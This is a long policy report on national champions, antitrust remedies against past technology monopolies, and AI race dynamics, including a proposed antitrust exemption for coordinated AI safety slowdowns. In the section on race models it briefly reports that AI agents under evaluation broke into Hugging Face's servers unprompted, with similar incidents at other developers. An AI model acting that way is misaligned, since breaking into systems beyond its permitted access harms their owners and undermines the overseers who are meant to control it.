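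Airbus is the main counterexample to the idea that national champions reduce competition, because it gave airlines a lasting alternative to Boeing, but the world market did not become less concentrated. Boeing and Douglas alone contributed 4,276 points (3,600 + 676) to the HHI in 1970. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving Boeing and Airbus with almost the whole market for large airliners. Two equal firms give an HHI of 5,000. If Neven and Seabright are right about McDonnell Douglas, Airbus partly replaced a competitor that might have lasted longer. It also prevented Boeing from having the market to itself if McDonnell Douglas had failed anyway.

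### American defence mergers after 1993

After the Cold War the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge but let them choose their partners. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited defence executives to a dinner that people in the industry now call "the last supper". He warned them that budget cuts would endanger at least half the firms in several lines of business, and urged them to combine. The Pentagon also let merged contractors charge some of their restructuring costs to government contracts.

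The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon on large systems, has fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. The whole market is less concentrated than that count suggests. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, calculate that the five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000, which left more than two-thirds for other firms. But the Pentagon can't buy a fighter aircraft from a company that supplies fuel or cleans barracks, so the number of suppliers for each weapon matters more than the total.

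Carril and Duggan studied four large mergers across 97 product categories between 1985 and 2001, comparing products that the same merger affected to very different degrees. When Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, Lockheed had 21.62 per cent of guided missile contracts and Martin Marietta had 4.86 per cent. The merger therefore added about 210 points to the HHI for missiles, which is twice the product of their shares. In the separate category of weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.68 per cent and Lockheed only 0.02, so the merger added less than one point. If mergers changed how the Pentagon bought things, the change should be larger for missiles than for weapons.

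Carril and Duggan found that the mergers reduced competition, as critics would expect. They estimate that a merger of two firms with 10 per cent of a market each would raise the share of spending that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by 6.8 percentage points from an average of 42 per cent. The share in cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, would rise by about five points from an average of 15 per cent. As a check, they examined a proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that the Justice Department blocked. Competition did not fall in the categories that this merger would have affected most.

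Carril and Duggan found no rise in costs after the mergers, even though less competition and more cost-plus contracts would be expected to cause one. Total spending in the categories that the mergers affected most fell relative to the others. Across 194 major weapons programmes, they estimated that costs rose one or two per cent more when the contractor had merged, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the government's power as a buyer held prices down. The government provides about 70 per cent of Lockheed Martin's revenue, so a contractor that overcharges on one programme risks losing the next.

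The study could have missed some harm. Its data lack unit prices for most products and include nothing on quality, so a contractor that kept its price but cut back on testing would look harmless. Contractors that didn't merge may also have raised their prices as competition weakened, which would hide the mergers' effect when comparing them with contractors that did.

The period also ends in 2001, and dependence may take longer to develop. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a security policy website, argues that once one contractor runs a programme without viable competitors, the government has little choice but to accept its terms. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*, a newcomer to submarine building would need billions of dollars for a shipyard before it could compete.

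The Pentagon has much less buying power over AI developers, because government contracts bring in only a small part of their revenue. A developer could lose all of these contracts and still grow. The reassuring result on costs is therefore a poor guide to what the government would pay for AI if only one or two developers were left.

### NASA's crew programme

After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it could send astronauts to the International Space Station only on Russian spacecraft, for as much as $90 million a seat. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with two American companies, $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. The companies would own their spacecraft, and NASA would buy flights. Both promised to be ready by 2017, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an overview by NASA's inspector general.

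NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule in 2020, three years late, and by June 2026 SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions. Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, but its propulsion system failed in several ways. The two astronauts, who had expected to be away for about ten days, came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

NASA did not hold Boeing to its fixed price, which was supposed to leave Boeing with the risk of overruns. In 2019 auditors found that NASA had paid Boeing nearly $300 million above that price. SpaceNews reported that NASA did so partly because it feared Boeing would leave the programme. The auditors also estimated that a seat on Starliner would cost $90 million and one on Crew Dragon $55 million, though Boeing disputed the method, according to GeekWire's *NASA watchdog report sharpens SpaceX vs Boeing spaceship cost debate*.

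NASA had also trusted Boeing, the more experienced company, too much. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 summary of a new audit, concludes that the agency accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules because of its long record in spaceflight. NASA did not use its limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training. If NASA had hired only one company in 2014, Boeing would have been a natural choice, and the agency might still have no American spacecraft for its crews.

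Since then NASA has repeatedly changed its mind about how much to rely on Boeing. It cut its firm order from six Starliner missions to four, with two more optional, according to FLYING's *NASA Downsizes Boeing Starliner Contract*. In May 2026 it announced that it would add six missions to SpaceX's contract without inviting other bids, according to the space blog Behind the Black's *NASA practically eliminates any Starliner flights before ISS retires* (2026). But in September it added two more Starliner launches, according to Scripps News' *NASA will add two more Starliner launches* (2026). CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026) reports that Boeing planned to test its repairs by flying the capsule without a crew in December or January.

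NASA has reason to want a second supplier. Its crews and both American cargo craft now in service depend on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket to reach the station. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the Dragon capsules immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American craft that could have replaced the capsules.

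The programme therefore gave NASA a working spacecraft but not much competition. If each company has an even chance of success, independent of the others, hiring two gives a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds but only a 25 per cent chance that both do. Hiring three raises the chance of at least two successes to 50 per cent. Sierra Nevada was a third finalist in 2014, but a contract with it would probably have cost billions more. A government that wants lasting competition in a difficult technology has to support more firms than it expects to need.

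### The five cases side by side

| Case | Firms chosen | Customer | Performance demanded | Could the government withdraw? | Concentration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | One | Telegraph users, then the public | American ownership | Only by suing | Many set makers, but one company licensed the main patents |
| European computing | One in each country | Home government and local businesses | Little beyond staying in business | Yes in law, rarely in practice | One main domestic maker in each country; IBM still first in Europe |
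| Airbus | One group | Airlines worldwide | Repayment of loans from sales | Yes, with each new model | Two makers of large airliners worldwide |
| US defence | None by name, but mergers encouraged | The Pentagon | Savings from mergers | It could cancel contracts but not mergers | Five large contractors, and fewer for each weapon |
| NASA crew | Two | NASA and a few private passengers | Safe flights at a fixed price by 2017 | Yes, by cutting orders | One working American supplier |

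Governments were most dependent on a supplier when they had merged the alternatives into it. French and British officials could threaten to stop supporting CII or ICL, but carrying out the threat would have meant buying from IBM, which they had set out to avoid. NASA was able to cut Boeing's order because it had SpaceX as a second supplier. It found it hard to drop Boeing altogether because that would have left it dependent on SpaceX.

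Airbus was also the only champion in its region, but foreign airlines could refuse its aircraft, so it had to improve. Customers outside the government's control restrain a champion only if other firms are free to serve them, however. RCA sold to millions of households and still collected royalties from its competitors, because nobody could legally make a good radio without its patents.

The type of support also mattered. Launch aid for one aircraft did not oblige anyone to finance the next, whereas the patent pool and the defence mergers were close to permanent. In AI, a short contract for computing power is a similarly limited commitment, but approval for a merger, or for a power plant that serves one company's campus, is much harder to reverse.

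### How much five cases can prove

The five cases here are all famous, so they can't show how often national champions succeed or become monopolies. People remember the champions that triumphed or collapsed. If governments backed 100 firms, 10 might become world leaders, 10 might fail spectacularly, and 80 might survive for a while and then merge into something else. A reader who had heard only of the famous 20 would think that such support succeeds half the time, when the most common result is unremarkable.

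Airbus alone gives an incomplete picture of European aircraft policy. Germany supported a small jet that airlines did not want, and Works in Progress notes that the project collapsed when the aid ended in 1977. Britain and France paid for Concorde, and only their own national airlines bought it. After Airbus succeeded, many observers, particularly in France, wanted to copy the model in other industries. Seabright, in *National and European Champions*, questioned whether its lessons would carry over.

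Five cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The table compares four features of each policy with one outcome. Suppose the outcome is either good or bad, and each feature has no effect on it and is present or absent as if by the toss of a coin. The chance that a given feature lines up perfectly with the outcome in all five cases, in one direction or the other, is then 2 in 32, and the chance that at least one of the four does so is about 23 per cent. A historian who looks for a pattern in five cases will therefore often find a meaningless one, and deciding afterwards what counts as a good outcome makes this more likely.

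The reasons officials gave at the time are stronger evidence than the pattern across the five cases. NASA paid Boeing more than the agreed price because it feared losing one of its two suppliers. That is direct evidence of how dependence weakens a government's bargaining position, and would be even if the other four cases had turned out differently.

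## What antitrust did to earlier technology monopolies

The US Navy helped create RCA in 1919, and the Justice Department sued the company about ten years later. A government could plan to treat AI the same way, backing a few developers now and leaving any monopoly to the courts. American cases over telephones, aluminium, computers and search engines give some idea of how well courts can correct a monopoly after it has formed.

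### The telephone monopoly that Washington accepted

By 1913 the telephone company AT&T owned the main long-distance network and was buying up local competitors. When the Justice Department threatened to sue, an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the Attorney General offering to sell the company's shares in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without official approval. In return, the government did not break up AT&T. In 1921 Congress made it easier again for AT&T to buy competitors. Federal and state commissions regulated the company's prices.

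AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, also made telephone equipment through Western Electric and did research at Bell Laboratories. Sixty years after Kingsbury's letter, the group still had more than 85 per cent of local service, about 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of equipment sales, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Its local companies controlled access to most customers, so a rival manufacturer could not sell many telephones if those companies refused to connect them.

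### Free patents after 1956

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Defense Department objected. Bell Laboratories had developed radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. AT&T won a pause in the case during the Korean War, and the Secretary of Defense later wrote that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

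The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both agreed to. Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on these patents. New patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on, so citations are a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, field and number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17 per cent more than the estimated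 0.115 without the decree.

Small, young companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 per cent, and everyone else by about 6 per cent. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences from Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and their citations did not rise. This makes it less likely that citations rose elsewhere only because Bell's patents happened to cover fields that were about to flourish. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry.

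However, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry at issue in the lawsuit, although 42 per cent of the patents belonged to it. They attribute this to Bell's control of the customers. Newcomers could now use Bell's inventions, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. Bell also shifted its own research towards telecommunications, which may have discouraged newcomers.

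The seven years of litigation reduced the value of the remedy. Patents lasted 17 years, and the average freed patent had only seven and a half years left. From early 1955, Bell also seems to have delayed the publication of new patents, because it could still charge royalties on any published after the decree.

### The 1984 breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, accusing it of refusing to connect competitors' equipment and long-distance services to its local networks. The Defense Department and the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, held out for a breakup. AT&T agreed to one in January 1982. Two years later its local networks became seven independent regional companies, which had to treat all long-distance companies equally and could not manufacture equipment.

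Bell's companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986. The number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

To measure the effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had at least five patents from 1965 to 1974 with closely related technologies in which it had fewer. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until 1982 and then diverged. American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicted, an increase of 19 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent). Average patent quality did not change. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from inventors and firms that had patented before 1981, so capable competitors had been waiting for access to the market.

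Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Laboratories. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without it, using a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that matched Bell's earlier patenting closely. Bell's successors filed 24 per cent fewer patents than estimated. But in a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than expected, an increase equal to 37 per cent of Bell's earlier average.

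The estimate for Bell is less secure than the one for the industry. IBM makes up almost half of the mix Bell is compared with, and the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the settlement with AT&T. If IBM then patented more because it was free of the lawsuit, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline. The industry estimate could overstate the gain to the country if engineers moved from the comparison technologies into telecommunications. Changes in patent law and telephone regulation around 1982 could also have contributed, but the increase is still 16 per cent without software and data patents, and research spending rose as well. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found a 15 per cent rise in oil patents after the Standard Oil breakup of 1911.

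Bell was a favourable case for a breakup because one part of the company controlled access to customers and could be separated from the rest. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) cautions that breakups can be enormously costly and make sense only if the benefits are large and cheaper measures would not achieve them.

### New competitors from state-built aluminium plants

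The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, was the only US producer of new aluminium until 1941. The Justice Department sued it in April 1937 and lost at trial, but an appeals court ruled in March 1945 that Alcoa held about 90 per cent of the aluminium ingot market and had monopolised it illegally. The war had changed the industry, so the court put off deciding whether to break up the company.

The federal government had paid for dozens of aluminium plants to supply aircraft makers. Chief Judge Knox (1950), in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, put their original cost at $620 million. The government's smelters could make 1,337 million pounds a year, about twice as much as Alcoa's. Congress had ordered officials to dispose of the plants in a way that encouraged competition. The officials sold or leased them to two newcomers, Reynolds and Kaiser, without insisting on recovering their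 cost. Reynolds had entered the industry in 1941 with a federal loan.

Competitors needed access to Alcoa's patents as well as to plants. Alcoa held patents on the process that one of the largest plants used, and TIME reported that Alcoa's refusal to license them had blocked a lease to Reynolds. Alcoa agreed to license them in early 1946. Attorney General Tom Clark still doubted that the government's plants could compete unless a court broke up Alcoa, according to TIME's *ALUMINUM*.

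The newcomers did better than Clark expected. In 1948 Alcoa produced 52 per cent of the country's new aluminium, Reynolds 27 per cent and Kaiser 21 per cent. The HHI for domestic production had fallen from 10,000 to about 3,900 without a breakup. The market was still concentrated, and the historian George David Smith calls it an oligopoly. Knox concluded in his final judgment that the sales had "not wholly overcome" the effects of the monopoly. He left Alcoa whole but ordered its main shareholders to give up their shares in either Alcoa or its Canadian sister company.

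Selling public assets changed the aluminium market faster than the lawsuit did, but the circumstances were unusual. The government owned a second aluminium industry because of the war, and demand was growing fast enough to support three producers. The US government has no comparable stock of AI data centres to sell today, because private companies own the largest sites, including Stargate's.

The new competition also needed protection later. Alcoa agreed to buy Reynolds in 1999, and the Justice Department sued over the deal in May 2000, according to its *United States' Response to Public Comments*. The department allowed the purchase after Alcoa agreed to sell some refining assets.

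### IBM and Microsoft

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising general-purpose computers. It dropped the case 13 years later, so no court ordered IBM to change anything. But soon after the suit started, IBM began to sell software separately from its machines, which opened a market for independent software companies. IBM's 1981 personal computer used an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and both suppliers could sell to IBM's competitors.

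Tim Wu, a legal scholar, argues in *The Curse of Bigness* that the antitrust lawsuit against IBM made the company more cautious about crushing other firms. Franklin Fisher, an economist who testified for IBM, thought the case had no merit because IBM had faced strong competition all along. Cheap microprocessors would probably have created a personal computer industry without the lawsuit, since Apple and others were selling machines before IBM. Microprocessors don't explain why IBM left the operating system to another company. The lawsuit might, but IBM was also in a hurry to catch up.

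The government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 over its efforts to stop Netscape's web browser from weakening Windows. In 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court overturned that order a year later but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. Under a settlement that a court approved in November 2002, Microsoft had to share technical information and let computer makers promote competing software. By then, Netscape belonged to AOL and had lost most of its users.

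Supporters of the antitrust case against Microsoft believe it kept the company from using Windows to hold back Google, which was then young. Sceptics give more credit to web services and smartphones, which made Windows matter less without ending its lead on desktop computers. The evidence can't settle this dispute, because researchers have no similar company that wasn't sued to compare with Microsoft. In the Bell case, they could compare thousands of Bell patents with similar ones.

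### The search case against Google

In October 2020 the Justice Department and several states accused Google of illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. Google handled about 90 per cent of searches and paid Apple, phone makers and browser companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. At a hearing that opened in April 2025, the Justice Department asked for a sweeping remedy, including the sale of Google's Chrome browser (CBS News, *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today*).

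In 2024 Mehta found that generative AI had not yet removed a search engine's need for user data. When he announced the remedy in September 2025, he wrote that the technology had changed the course of the case. Millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and investors were giving the chatbots' makers far more money than any recent search company had raised. Mehta thought a court should be cautious about interfering in this contest, so he refused to order the sale of Chrome and let Google keep paying for default placement. He was willing to reconsider the payments if competition did not recover.

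AI also led Mehta to broaden the order, because he did not want Google to repeat its search strategy with chatbots. For six years, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini app. For example, it cannot require phone makers to install Gemini to get Google's app store, or forbid them to install ChatGPT as well. Default agreements can last only a year. Google also has to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results. AI developers that plan to compete in search can qualify. Google does not have to share its Gemini models.

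The order partly resembles the 1956 decree, since competitors gain access to an input while the dominant firm can still pay for the best route to customers. But Google has much less control over that route than Bell had, because anyone can install a chatbot in a minute, whereas Bell could refuse to connect another company's telephone.

Google and government enforcers have both appealed in the search monopoly case. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the ruling against Google and bar the company from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states warn that Google could otherwise use the "fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" to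 pay to remain the default search engine (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, more than six years after the complaint. Meanwhile, Google has told the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than the court's existing order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

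In a separate case over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law but declined to break up the company, in an order made public in September 2026. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies in both cases are too weak for the offences. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American enforcers have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

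### Years in court and months between models

| Case | Complaint | Outcome | Years, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | April 1937 | Final judgment without a breakup, 1950 | 13 |
| Bell patents | January 1949 | Free licences, January 1956 | 7 |
| IBM | January 1969 | Case dropped, January 1982 | 13 |
| Bell breakup | November 1974 | Breakup, January 1984 | 9 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Conduct rules, November 2002 | 4.5 |
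| Google search | October 2020 | Conduct rules and data sharing, September 2025 | 5 |

The recent cases were faster, but still slow compared with AI development. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google over search, and it had hundreds of millions of users by the time of the remedy. In early 2025, Nagle and Yue measured a 13-week lag before open-weight models caught up with the best closed models. The search case took at least 19 times that long to go from complaint to remedy.

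Antitrust may arrive too late to help, or fast markets may need it less because competitors displace a leader before a court can. Which is right depends on how long market power lasts. If it has the same chance of ending every month and lasts L years on average, the chance that it outlasts a case of T years is e^(−T/L). The table assumes that the case takes five years and that the remedy ends the firm's market power completely.

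| Average life of market power | Chance that it outlasts the case | Average years of harm before the remedy | Average years of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Almost none | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 years | 37% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 years | 78% | 4.4 | 15.6 |

A lawsuit is pointless if market power usually lasts six months, though customers lose little in that time, but a remedy is worthwhile even after a long delay if market power lasts 20 years. The Bell breakup came nine years after the complaint and 70 years after Kingsbury's letter, and patenting was still higher in 1990. Delay wastes the largest share of a remedy's value when market power lasts long enough to do real damage but no longer than roughly the length of the case.

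A long antitrust case suits some parts of the AI industry better than others. A lead in model quality often lasts only months, so a five-year case about one model would make little sense. Control of chips, cloud capacity and electricity can last much longer, and some of Anthropic's cloud commitments run until 2036. If the Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia led to a complaint in 2027 and the case took five years, a remedy in 2032 could still matter.

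The turnover of models also makes developers seem to lose power faster than they do. Customers can stay with a firm while it replaces its products, as Anthropic's did in 2025. A dominant firm can also use profits from an old market to win a new one, as the states fear Google will do through its payments. The formula omits this because it assumes market power fades by itself at a steady rate.

Rapid change could also make a monopoly permanent sooner. If Korinek and Vipra's intelligence feedback loop took hold, competition might end before an antitrust trial began. No remedy in the first table came quickly enough to prevent that.

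## Racing, safety agreements and the antitrust exemption dispute

Slower AI development would give courts more time to deal with a monopoly. In 2026 several leading developers said they wanted to slow down so that safety research could keep up. They couldn't simply agree to this, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An exemption would allow such an agreement, but it would also relax competition rules for some of the firms that governments already favour.

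### Why fewer competitors might be safer

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. With fewer competitors, each has less to lose by delaying a release. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In the model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is "enmity", the paper's term for how much a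 team minds losing. If enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's ability and the leader is ahead by g. If the leader chooses a caution of s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own caution to just below s − g, which makes winning worth about s − g to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than g/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a caution of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2. Adding a team weaker than the runner-up changes nothing, but adding one almost as good as the leader makes the race more dangerous.

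Teams may instead know only their own ability. If abilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and there are n teams (at least two), each does best to set its caution at its ability divided by 1 + (n − 1)e. The best of n teams has an average ability of n/(n + 1), so the average risk of disaster is

1 − n / [(n + 1)(1 + (n − 1)e)]

| Teams | Risk with enmity 0.5 | Risk with enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
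| 2 | 55.6% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 68.0% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 40.5% |

At the higher level of enmity, every extra team increases the risk. At the lower level, a third team slightly reduces it, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and so can be more cautious. Beyond three teams, the added pressure outweighs this benefit. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams are most dangerous when cutting corners affects who wins more than skill does.

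In the same model, teams also have a reason to cooperate. With three teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average team's result is worth 0.25 if they race and 0.67 if all of them choose full caution. But each team could gain a little by secretly cutting its own caution, so an agreement would need some way to check compliance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its usual name, a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason to cheat.

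### What the race model leaves out

A team with no rivals would choose full caution in this model, since caution only slows it down. A real monopolist also has to pay for safety tests, may be too confident in its own work, and doesn't bear most of the harm a disaster would do to other people. It might test less than a firm with competitors, and customers who noticed would have no other supplier. The model also ends when a team wins, so it doesn't cover what a safe but unchecked winner might do with its power.

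Having several developers also makes failures easier to interpret. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's servers without being asked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that similar but less severe incidents happened there and at other companies. That suggests a problem with the technology rather than with one company's methods. With only one developer, outsiders would find it much harder to distinguish between the two.

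One country also cannot control the number of teams. If two American developers merged or both slowed down, Chinese developers would still be racing. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), a Just Security commentary by Schnabel and Crane, cites testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He said American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by only four to six. A six-month American pause could erase that lead.

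A slowdown by American companies might not help China catch up, because some Chinese developers improve their models by distilling American ones. If American companies kept their new models from the public for a while, there would be less to copy. But a developer needs only one advanced model to copy, so this works only if every company with a comparable model holds it back. Schnabel and Crane therefore see competition with China as a reason for American companies to coordinate, whereas opponents of a slowdown see it as a reason to keep racing.

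### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and outright deals to restrict output, as illegal in themselves and don't consider justifications for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can respond that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

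An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like a deal to restrict output. In the earlier example, the leader earns $200 million a month until a follower catches up, so a follower that agreed to wait three more months would give the leader another $600 million. The leader would gain this whether or not anyone used the time to make models safer.

Safety is a weak defence in such cases because of a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, so defendants can't justify it by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The Court left room for professional rules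 that regulate competition without suppressing it. A shared method for testing AI models would therefore be easier to defend than a shared release date.

Judges have reason to be suspicious, because companies have agreed to slow a technology down before, when the public would have been better off if they had raced. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled that year.

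Under current law, any AI developer can slow down alone, and developers can campaign together for a law that slows all of them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. A private agreement to slow down is legally riskier. Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, and in June Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

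The fear of lawsuits seems to discourage milder cooperation too. According to Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's members have been careful even in discussing how to recognise distillation, and haven't discussed how to counter it. The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. However, companies that want an exemption have an interest in stressing the legal danger, and Schnabel and Crane accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep developers from cooperating.

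### The bills of June and July 2026

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, made the first proposal in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's version on 13 July. Ten days later the senators introduced a separate bill, with Latta and Representative George Whitesides leading it in the House.

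All three texts cover sharing information and assistance about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. They also all address coordinated delays, but their wording differs. Latta's text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protects companies that exchange information or assistance in order to coordinate a delay, as does the Senate amendment (Congressional Record, 2026). The separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also protects the agreement to delay itself.

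| Proposal | Conduct covered, besides sharing threat information | Who must receive notice of a delay | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latta amendment, June | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Offered for the House defence bill |
| Schiff–Banks amendment, July | The same | Attorney General | Ordered to lie on the table, so senators could call it up later |
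| Separate bill, July | Agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Referred to the judiciary committees of both chambers |

The separate bill would require companies to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the listed risks was essentially their only purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make those risks worse overall. Customers and competitors could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

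The bill treats delays more loosely than these safeguards suggest. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance, but they wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the notices secret, so a customer might never learn of a delay. It also states that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but it doesn't repeat this for delays. A price-fixing deal would presumably still fail the purpose test, though a clear ban would be safer.

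The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a response to foreign theft. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026) stresses Chinese espionage, and *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026) opens with distillation. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026) lists Google and the Law Reform Institute among the supporters. Schnabel and Crane had drafted an earlier proposal through the institute.

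The separate bill went to committee in July, according to two pages on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup, *S. 5105* (2026) and *H.R. 9914* (2026). The defence bill looked like a faster route because Congress passes one every year. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, but the exemption had not become law by then.

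### From Amodei's essay to the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei published the pacing essay on the weekend of 12 and 13 September. He argues that AI's growing ability to build better AI and the Hugging Face incident make a slower pace necessary, and he proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

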